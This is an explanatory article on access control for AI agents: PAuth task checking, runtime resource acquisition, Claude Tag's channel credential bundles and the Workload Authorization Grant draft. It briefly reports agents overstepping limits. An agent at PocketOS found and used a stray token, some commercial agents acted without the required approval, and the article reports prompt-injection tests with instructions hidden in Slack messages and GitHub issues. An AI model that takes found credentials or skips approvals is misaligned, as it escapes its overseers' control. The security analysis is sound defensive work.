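|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 29 of 100 | 0 of 634 |
| Rewritten to include every value | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 634 |

GPT-4.1 did the translation in the main tests. GPT-5-Mini, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Sonnet-4.5 made no mistakes on smaller sets of tasks. The results were the same on OpenClaw, a separate agent platform where the services exchanged envelopes over a network. Translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending mainly on the model. This cost applies once per service, so translation for a task that used eight services would cost at most about $0.30.

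The result of zero unjustified calls is more convincing than a similar result for a model trained to resist attacks, because ordinary software makes the final comparison and an attacker gains nothing by rewording an instruction. The result of zero unnecessary questions is less convincing, because Sharma and colleagues rewrote the tasks to remove ambiguity. One original task asks the agent to update next month's rent payment without giving the new rent, which somebody would have to supply in everyday use. The rewritten version sets it to 1200.00.

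The agent can look up missing values before it submits the task, then highlight what it added for the user to confirm. But an attacker can tamper with the files the agent reads. If the agent takes an email address from one of those files, the wrong address becomes part of the task unless the user notices it.

Translation errors can also be less obvious. In one banking task, a user who has moved house asks the agent to update a standing order with the new landlord's account and rent. The printed slice looks for a standing order that already pays the new landlord. Someone who has just moved would normally still have an order for the old landlord, so the bank would find nothing to update and ask the user. Sharma and colleagues expect most translation errors to be safe in this way, because the bank allows only calls that match.

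The same task includes a refund of 10.00 to a friend. The slice selects the first recent payment of 10.00 to the user and sends the money back to whoever made it. If two people had each sent 10.00, the refund could go to the wrong person. An agent running a similar model might make the same choice, and the bank would then allow the payment because it matched the slice.

### What services would have to change

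Every service in a PAuth task has to see the whole text of the task. Chase also learns the user's Citi balance, which it needs in order to check the amount. Sharma and colleagues accept this loss of privacy as unavoidable, since a service can't check whether an agent is following a task the service hasn't seen. Many users would accept it when the services are two banks, but Helen's employer might object to sending her instructions about supplier disputes to every service her agent uses.

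Each service also needs a language model and an API where it can check calls, so PAuth doesn't suit an agent that clicks through websites in the user's logged-in browser. For services that don't adopt PAuth, a company can run a proxy that checks each call and then makes an ordinary OAuth request. But the proxy has to hold the users' OAuth tokens, so an intruder who took control of it could do much the same damage as the one at Context.ai.

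Services would also have to stop accepting ordinary tokens for sensitive actions. If Railway had supported PAuth but kept accepting its old tokens, the agent at PocketOS could still have used the one it found.

### When nobody knows the steps in advance

The restricted Python has no loops, so the bank's model has to write out repeated steps one by one. Where a value depends on a language model's judgement, PAuth uses a placeholder that no value can match. Both limits matter much more for Helen's 30-hour invoice check than for a credit card payment. On Monday morning, she doesn't know which suppliers her agent will need to contact, and the agent will write each email itself. So the mail service would ask her about all 90 emails, and the first request would stop the run until she answered.

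Sharma and colleagues recommend that agents plan further ahead and submit one comprehensive task instead of many small ones. This works if the agent can find out enough to make the plan. Zhou and Zhang point out in their November survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), that an agent often receives permission before its plan is complete. It may discover a file or choose a different tool only after seeing earlier results.

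The permissions an agent needs also depend on how it chooses to do the task. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent could prepare a report from approved records on the company's own computers, or it could retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it includes, even though the task doesn't require the extra access.

They therefore want agents to compare plans before asking for more access. If *G* is the set of permissions the agent already has and *A*(π) is the set that plan π needs, the agent should first look for an adequate plan that needs no new permissions (*A*(π) ⊆ *G*). It should ask for more only if it can't find one. Deciding whether such a plan is good enough is hard and may require the user's judgement.

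Some limits also apply to a whole task and can't be checked one call at a time. Suppose a user allows an agent to buy one item, and that agent hands the job to two other agents that may each buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but the user gets two items. The same can happen when a shop doesn't reply in time and the agent tries again, unaware that the first order went through.

Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record in which an agent reserves the purchase before making it. If the shop doesn't reply, the reservation stays in place until somebody finds out what happened. Reusing the same reference number can help the shop recognise a repeated order, but it won't help if the agent responds to the delay by ordering from another shop.

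### Resources an agent acquires during a run

Over a long task, an agent may also obtain access that didn't exist when the user gave permission. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent permitted to spend $20 on one isolated computer with read-only access. The agent orders the right product at the right price, and every check on the purchase succeeds, but the provider supplies a computer with an administrator's credential. PAuth could confirm that the order matched the task, but that wouldn't reveal what the new credential allowed.

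Price limits can also fail when an agent signs up for four free workers under different names, though the user wanted only one. An agent could also get a refund for a service while keeping a credential that still works, then spend the refund on another service.

Zhu and Wang propose putting every new resource in a store that the agent can't open. Software then queries the provider to find out what the resource can actually do, and compares this with limits that the user or employer set beforehand. The comparison includes everything else the agent has acquired, so the software can refuse a combination of permissions that would each be harmless alone. For example, the rules might let an agent read sensitive data or publish to the internet, but not both. If the resource passes, the agent gets a reference to it instead of the credential itself. The software repeats the check each time the agent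 uses the resource.

In their tests, this system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They also connected parts of the Codex and Gemini command-line tools to local containers (isolated environments for running software). Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised start. No model chose the actions and no outside provider was involved, so the tests can't show how often the system would interrupt a real agent.

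Getting the information would be the hardest part. Zhu and Wang listed 39 facts that their check needs and looked for them in 32 items from five public sources, including the MCP specification. Of the 1,248 possible entries (39 facts for each of 32 items), 1,230 were missing. A company would need custom software to inspect what each provider had created. It would also have to ensure that providers never sent a credential directly to the agent.

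### Asking for more permission during the task

If an agent needs more access than it has, the service could return an error that identifies the missing permission. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes standard error messages for this, as an addition to RFC 9396. The agent could then request only that permission instead of failing or asking for everything at the start, though somebody would still have to decide whether to grant it.

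Zhou and Zhang distinguish between making a choice the user has already allowed and expanding what the user allowed. If Helen permits her agent to send a summary to a company's designated contact, the agent can look up that person's address in a trusted directory without asking her. But if a document contains an instruction to copy in somebody else, doing so would be a new disclosure, and only Helen or another authorised person can approve it.

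An employer could make more of these choices beforehand. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) suggests giving an agent a small amount of access and letting it request more, up to a fixed ceiling. Each request uses part of a budget that refills over time, and more powerful access uses more of it. The agent can see these amounts when it plans, and can give back access it no longer needs. It doesn't tire of considering each request as a person would, but it also has no natural reason to save its budget. Developers would have to make it prefer plans that use less of the budget, while separate software enforced the ceiling.

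Current products leave more of these decisions to the user or to another model. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June and found that the agents mostly relied on frequent permission prompts or automatic reviews that users could barely control. In Claude's chatbot, a tool set to "Needs approval" sometimes created an email draft without asking. ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail in its remote browser without approval, although the ordinary chat mode required it.

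Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research systems and found that only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two of those six allowed changes only between sessions, so users could not change a permission during a 30-hour run.

So asking midway solves the problem only when an earlier decision already contains the answer. Otherwise the user still has to decide, though often on a better question. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving the agent limited access to explore, then having it request the permissions its chosen plan needs. With read-only access, Helen's agent could compare the invoices and prepare all 90 emails. It could then submit a second task containing every address and the full text of each email. PAuth could check this task exactly, because no values would be missing.

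Helen would have one request to answer instead of 90, though the emails would still wait until she saw it. She would also have to read all 90 emails carefully enough to notice that one supplier doesn't owe $40,000. If she missed it, the mail service would send the demand, because it would match what she had approved.

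## Claude Tag: giving the agent its own accounts

Helen has to approve the 90 emails because her agent would send them from her account. An agent with its own accounts could send them under its own name, within limits an administrator had set beforehand. Anthropic released such an agent, Claude Tag, on 23 June 2026 as a public beta for the workplace chat service Slack. Anyone in a channel can tag Claude to give it a task, which may take hours or days. In *Claude Tag*, Dern (2026), who works in marketing at the security company Oasis Security, called it the clearest mainstream example so far of where the major AI vendors are heading.

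### Why Anthropic stopped using the requester's accounts

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons why acting as the user fails. Agents now schedule their own work and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off. In a shared channel, several people may also direct the same agent, so no one person's permissions are right every time.

The argument about absent users is the weaker one, since Anthropic still sells scheduled tasks that run under a single user's accounts. These work well enough while that person keeps the same job and permissions. The argument is more convincing for work that should continue after the person who set it up has left, such as a weekly invoice check for the finance team.

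Borrowed credentials are harder to use in shared channels. Anthropic's example is a channel where three engineers and a product manager are debugging together. Suppose the engineers can read the code and the product manager can't. If Claude used the permissions of whoever wrote last, it would lose access to the code whenever the product manager commented. If it combined everyone's permissions, the product manager could read the code through Claude. If it used only the permissions they all had, it couldn't read the code it was supposed to debug.

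Limiting Claude to permissions that every member shares also gets less practical as a channel grows. If each of 20 members independently had a 90% chance of having access to a system, the chance that all 20 had it would be only 12%. Colleagues' permissions overlap more than this assumes, but a single guest without access could still keep Claude out of a system that everyone else uses.

Anthropic's answer is to have an administrator decide what Claude can do in each channel, whoever is asking.

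### How a request gets its credentials

Claude posts in Slack as the Claude app, opens pull requests on GitHub as a separate Claude GitHub App, and reaches a company's data warehouse through a service account. An administrator collects the credentials and repository permissions into an access bundle, then attaches the bundle to the whole organisation, one workspace or one channel. Claude might have read-only access to the warehouse in a general channel and write access in the data team's private one.

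When several bundles apply, Claude Tag handles credentials and repository permissions differently, according to Pluto Security, a security company that tested it in a live workspace. Claude uses the credential attached most narrowly, so a channel's read-only key replaces a workspace's broader key. Repository permissions add up, so an administrator can't take a repository away from one channel by attaching a smaller bundle there.

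Anthropic's *How agent identity works* describes what happens to a request:

1. Someone tags Claude in a channel, or a scheduled task starts.
2. Claude works in a sandbox, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. The company's credentials are never in it.
3. When Claude needs an outside system, its request goes through Agent Proxy, software at the boundary between the sandbox and other networks. The proxy compares the destination with rules that the administrator has set.
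4. If the destination matches a connection in the channel's bundle, the proxy takes the credential from a separate store and adds it to the request. It can forward requests to other permitted sites without a credential, and it blocks the rest.
5. The result appears in the Slack thread, under Claude's name.

If an agent searched its files for a token, as the one at PocketOS did, it would find none of these credentials, though it might still find a key that a programmer had left in a repository. The proxy also limits where Claude can send data. When Pluto Security asked Claude to contact a server that no rule allowed, the proxy blocked the request, and Anthropic's log recorded the Slack user, channel and thread.

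Claude could still misuse these credentials. If the channel's service account can delete warehouse tables, so can Claude.

Direct messages still follow the borrowed-credential model, in which Claude uses the user's own connected accounts and the results carry that person's name. Pluto Security's testers tried to use the company's credentials by messaging Claude directly, but it wouldn't start work until they had connected their own account. Anthropic recommends direct messages for personal work such as drafting email. If Helen gave Claude the invoice job in a direct message, it would still depend on her account, whereas the same job in a finance channel could continue after she left.

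### Reading a repository through Claude

Suppose Marcus, a contractor, is in the payments team's channel. GitHub doesn't let him open the payments repository, but the channel's bundle lets Claude read it. Marcus asks Claude how refunds work, and Claude reads the code and posts an explanation. GitHub lets Claude read the code because the request comes from the Claude GitHub App, which has permission.

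Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Tag allows this. It calls the arrangement unusual but thinks agents that work on their own for a whole team need it.

Hardy's compiler likewise used its own permission to write to a file its users couldn't touch. Nobody at Tymshare had meant to give users that power, but an administrator deliberately gave the payments channel its access. That may have been sensible when the channel contained six engineers. If one of them invites Marcus months later to answer a question about a deadline, he can use everything in the bundle, and the administrator may not know he has joined.

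The arrangement has advantages. A product manager can ask how a feature works without a GitHub account, and an engineer might well have pasted the relevant code into the channel for her anyway. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026) adds that people can't bring their own privileges into a channel through Claude. An engineer with a role as broad as the one Kiro used couldn't pass that role to Claude by tagging it. An administrator would have to give Claude that access separately, and would have a reason to consider whether Claude needed it.

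Tenable, a security company, concludes that Slack's channel settings have become part of a company's access controls. In most workspaces anyone can join a public channel and so could use a bundle attached to it. The people who handle channel invitations may never have had to decide who can access code or customer records.

Pluto Security tested whether people could get around these limits without an invitation. Someone who wasn't a member of a private channel asked Claude to summarise it, and Claude said it couldn't find the channel. Even a member got nothing when asking from outside the channel.

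Claude keeps notes that it can use in later work, and these notes can carry information between public channels. One user had Claude save a fact in a public channel, and the fact reached another user in a different public channel. If Claude saved an explanation based on restricted code, that explanation could spread in the same way.

### Whose account is in the bundle?

Anthropic says a shared channel involves no personal credentials. This is true of GitHub, where Claude has its own app. For other services that connect through OAuth, such as Google Drive, Tenable found that the bundle reuses the credential of the administrator who connected them. Everyone in the channel may then be using the administrator's access, which is often broader than their own.

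An administrator who approves Claude's connection to Drive while logged in to his own account may let everyone in a channel use his files. Drive's records would then probably show his name, and the connection might fail when he left the company. A company can avoid this by creating a Drive account for Claude and signing in to it before approving the connection. Anthropic recommends such dedicated accounts, according to Pluto Security.

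### Objections to standing access

*AI Agent Access Control*, by the identity software company Curity, accepts both of Anthropic's reasons and agrees that agents need their own identity. Curity mainly objects that Claude keeps its access between tasks. It wants each agent to receive access for one task and lose it when the task ends, so that an idle agent has no working credential for anyone to steal or misuse. Curity sells a product that works this way.

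It also objects that nothing in Claude Tag evaluates each request in context. Agent Proxy checks every request that leaves the sandbox, but only to determine whether the destination is allowed and which credential to add. It could treat correcting one customer's address and exporting the whole customer table the same way if both requests went to the same service. The service account's permissions might allow one and block the other, but they don't depend on who asked or why.

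Standing access affects scheduled work most. Pluto Security set up a daily job by posting one sentence in a channel, with no approval step. Any other member could have done the same, and could also have edited or stopped the job. Such jobs keep running after their creator leaves the organisation, but stop if the creator is removed from the channel.

This works better for the invoice check, because nobody has to rebuild the job when Helen leaves and it doesn't stop at noon with 50 suppliers still to contact. But closing an employee's account also stops forgotten jobs that ran through it, and Claude Tag lacks that safeguard. Administrators can see a list of all scheduled jobs, but Pluto Security found that it doesn't show who created each one.

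When Claude uses its own account, a service's log may not show who asked it to act, which is a different gap from the one borrowed credentials leave. If Claude emailed a supplier to demand $40,000 while working in the finance channel, the mail service would log Claude's account, and the company would have to check Slack to find out who had asked. Pull requests make this easy because they link back to the Slack thread. In a service without such links, an investigator might have to match timestamps in the two logs.

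Anthropic says it records every network call made with the agent's credentials, but the log that administrators can download leaves out Git and MCP traffic. Pluto Security had Claude create a GitHub issue and found no trace of it in that log. GitHub's own records would still attribute the issue to Claude, so a company needs each service's log as well as Anthropic's.

A shared agent also reads text from many people. Pluto Security hid instructions in Slack messages, GitHub issues and repository documents, and Claude refused all the harmful ones. The testers tried only a limited number of attacks and advise companies to assume that one will eventually work. The attacker would then have the channel's access, which could be far less than an employee's logged-in browser offers if the channel is set up narrowly.

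### How much access should a channel have?

Anthropic reports that the teams that get the most from Claude give it generous access from the start and cut back later. This fits the company's experience that each connected system makes the others more useful, because Claude can combine a Slack thread, a document and a database query in one answer. But Anthropic recommends starting with a basic set of permissions in a few channels, reading the audit records and adding access one grant at a time.

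The cautious version is easier to defend for any channel that handles sensitive data. Cutting back later requires someone to notice which permissions Claude doesn't need, and excess access usually goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. The engineer who ran Kiro also had more access than expected, which was discovered only through an outage.

Anthropic says administrators can match a channel's permissions to its least-privileged member. In the payments channel, Claude would then lose access to the repository because Marcus can't open it. This closes the gap, but somebody has to review the bundle each time a person joins. In a large channel, administrators again have to find systems that all 20 people can use.

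Tenable recommends keeping bundles small, letting only named administrators invite people to sensitive channels, and reviewing each channel's members and permissions together. A company can also require people to log in to Claude and have a suitable role before they direct it. Claude then treats messages from anyone else in the thread as untrusted. That requirement could keep Marcus from using Claude at all, but if the company gives him the role, he gets the same access as the engineers.

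Tenable also advises companies to use each person's own permissions where the task allows, and to reserve shared identities for long-running jobs and team automation. Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, made this choice separately for each tool. One query used a token issued on the employee's behalf, the agent used its own identity for a data warehouse, and the surrounding software sent email only after approval. Access to a payroll lookup should probably depend on who is asking, but a nightly report sent to the whole team doesn't need that check.

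### Checking the requester's permissions as well

In June, Anthropic announced plans for two more controls. One would let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening Claude's access. The other would let Claude act only if both the channel's profile and the requester's own permissions allowed it.

| Who asks about the payments repository | Does the channel's bundle include it? | Using the requester's account | Claude Tag now | With the planned check |
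|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer with access | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Marcus, who has no access | Yes | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| An engineer with access | No | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Marcus, who has no access | No | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Neither control seems to have shipped. In mid-July, Tenable still described both as planned, and the identity tokens described in Anthropic's later documentation contain nothing about the person who made the request.

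The case for checking the requester is strong. The check would block Marcus even if the administrator hadn't foreseen that someone would invite him. It would also preserve the access rules a company has already worked out, which was one of the main attractions of borrowed credentials. Claude's own limits would still apply, so an engineer with excessive permissions couldn't pass them on to Claude.

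The check would protect less than the table suggests, because Claude posts its answers where the whole channel can read them. If an engineer asked about refunds, the check would pass and Marcus would see the explanation. Writing for the OpenID Foundation, South recommended considering everyone who will see an agent's output, which is stricter than checking the person who asks. In a shared channel, that again means finding permissions that everyone has.

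Scheduled jobs are harder to handle because no one is making a request when they run, so there is no requester whose permissions Claude can check. If Claude checked the permissions of the job's creator instead, the invoice check would stop working when Helen left, as it does with borrowed credentials. If Claude checked no one's permissions, Marcus could get around the restriction by scheduling a summary of the repository for the next morning. An administrator could require approval for scheduled jobs that use restricted systems, then let approved jobs run on the channel's permissions alone.

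The software would also need to match a Slack user to the same person's GitHub account, then find out what that person may do. Tenable notes that Claude Tag has no such mapping. Companies with a central login system could supply one fairly easily, but a contractor with a separate GitHub account might be hard to match.

Approving individual actions would suit rare, risky steps, such as deleting a table. During an unattended run, however, the job waits until someone answers, as it does with approval by phone.

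### The Workload Authorization Grant

Many of Claude Tag's connections use API keys or other long-lived credentials that Anthropic stores. An intruder could copy the stored credentials, as one probably did with Context.ai's tokens. If several agents share a key, the service can't tell them apart, and a company can't cut one off without replacing the key for all of them.

The Workload Authorization Grant (WAG) replaces the stored key with a short-lived statement in which the platform vouches for the agent. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, published a first draft in August 2026, building on the identity framework of Kasselman and colleagues. He wrote it for platforms where users constantly create agents, often one for each channel or repository. Those users usually can't issue credentials for the services the agents need, so in practice all the agents share one credential.

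In the August draft, the grant works like this:

1. An administrator tells a service's authorization server, once, to trust statements from the platform. The administrator also decides which permissions go with which kinds of agent. Nobody has to hand over a secret, because the server can fetch the platform's public keys.
2. A user creates an agent on the platform. Nobody has to register it with the service.
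3. When the agent needs the service, the platform signs a statement that identifies the agent, the destination and an expiry time.
4. The platform's software presents the statement to the authorization server, which checks the signature, the destination and the expiry time, and confirms that it trusts this platform.
5. If the server accepts the statement, it issues a short-lived access token that works only at that service. It must not issue a refresh token, so the agent needs a new statement to continue.

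A simplified version of the draft's example statement looks like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "agent-platform/acme",
  "sub": "agent-7f3d9a2e",
  "aud": "ticket-service",
  "iat": 1785271680,
  "exp": 1785271980,
  "name": "Support Triage Agent",
  "groups": ["support-eng"],
  "roles": ["responder"]
}
```

The `iat` and `exp` fields give the times of issue and expiry, which are 300 seconds apart. The `sub` field identifies the agent, whereas in the earlier token for Helen's email it held her name. The platform can rename an agent but can never reuse its identifier for another agent, so a new agent can't inherit a retired agent's permissions by accident. The service can use the groups and roles to decide what the agent may do.

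On a 30-hour run with one-hour access tokens, the platform would sign 30 statements, one at the start and 29 for renewals. Each time, the platform confirms that the agent still exists, but as with refresh tokens, nobody checks whether the company still wants the work done.

### Access after an agent is retired

To retire an agent, the platform stops signing statements for it. The August draft includes no way to tell the authorization server that the agent is gone, so anything already issued keeps working until it expires. If the platform signs a five-minute statement at 12:00 and the company retires the agent a moment later, someone could still exchange the statement just before 12:05 for a one-hour access token. Access could therefore last up to 65 minutes after the agent is retired. If the platform's software exchanges each statement as soon as it gets it, the limit is closer to an hour.

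Claude Tag's own statements last longer. According to Anthropic's *Identity token reference*, they are valid for ten minutes, and Anthropic can't revoke them early.

| Statement lifetime | Access token lifetime | Longest leftover access |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (the draft's example) | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1 hour | 65 minutes |
| 10 minutes (Claude Tag) | 1 hour | 70 minutes |
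| 10 minutes | 8 hours | 8 hours 10 minutes |

The service chooses how long its access tokens last, so it has much more influence over the total than the platform does. The limit matters mostly for stolen tokens. Anthropic's *Federated cloud access* explains that when an administrator removes an authorization server from Claude Tag, Claude stops using it within about a minute, even if the token is still valid. A thief with a copy of the token could keep using it until it expired.

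This is much safer than the refresh tokens that Context.ai stored. If its agents had used a grant like this, an intruder who copied the access tokens in March would have lost access within about an hour of the company shutting down its servers. But the platform's signing key becomes the main target, because an intruder with a copy could write statements for any agent the platform hosts, from anywhere, until the platform withdrew the key. The security section of Carleton's draft is mostly unwritten, though he lists the theft of statements and the reliance on the platform among the subjects to cover.

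### One signature for every customer

The August draft requires a platform to use a separate issuer, with its own address and keys, for each customer. A service that trusted one customer's issuer would then automatically reject another customer's agents. Claude Tag uses the same issuer for all organisations, so a valid signature shows only that the statement came from Anthropic.

The company also has to check the agent's identifier, which includes an organisation number. Anthropic warns that ordinary software libraries don't do this automatically. This check would be especially easy to forget with AWS, because all customers' statements for AWS have the same destination. If Helen's company forgot it, another Claude Tag customer who knew the name of the company's AWS role might be able to connect an agent to that role. Anthropic offers a test that can catch this error when a company connects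 its own gateway, but not when it connects AWS directly.

Anthropic recommends the strictest form of the check, in which the service lists the exact agents it accepts. Someone has to update the list when a team deletes and recreates a channel, because the new channel's agent has a new identifier. The looser form accepts any agent from the organisation, including those in channels that don't exist yet. This is more convenient and closer to the draft, in which a service must recognise new agents without registering them. But Claude Tag's statements don't include the groups and roles that the draft uses to tell agents apart, so a service that treats the finance channel differently has to recognise that channel or its agent by identifier.

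### Acting for a person

The August draft of WAG covers agents that act on their own behalf and leaves acting for a user out of scope. Carleton expects later documents to combine WAG with delegation, for example through the `act` field from RFC 8693. The mail service could then identify both the finance channel's agent as the sender of an email and Helen as the person who asked for it.

For now, Claude has a separate route for work on behalf of one person. According to WorkOS, the company's login system signs a statement about the employee when she logs in. Claude exchanges this statement for an access token at a service's authorization server, and she doesn't have to approve each service separately. The service can identify the employee the request is for, and her employer controls the connection centrally. Curity's objection still applies to shared channels, because a service there can't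 base a decision on both the agent and the person who asked.

### The December beta

Anthropic announced support for WAG on 8 December 2026. The beta is public for Claude Tag, but it is still private for Claude Managed Agents, a service companies use to build their own agents (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials*).

The monitoring company Datadog and the product analytics company PostHog accept the grants in their MCP servers. Defakto, an identity provider for agents, also supports them, and Okta is building support. A service can trust the customer's identity provider instead of dealing with every agent platform separately. CVS Health uses WAG to connect its agents to internal MCP servers, and its teams can build new agents without asking an administrator to set up access for each one.

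WAG is still a draft at the IETF, though Anthropic calls it an open standard. Engineers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta, Defakto and Ping Identity submitted it together. In August, Carleton had described his version as exploratory and had left open whether it should be a separate document.

Most of Claude Tag's connections will probably keep using stored credentials for some time. Pluto Security counted 46 tools in Claude Tag's connector catalogue, but Anthropic named only Datadog and PostHog as having MCP servers that accept the grants. Companies can also use short-lived statements to connect AWS, Google Cloud and their own internal systems. If a service accepts neither the grants nor the statements, an administrator still has to give Anthropic a key or an OAuth login to store.
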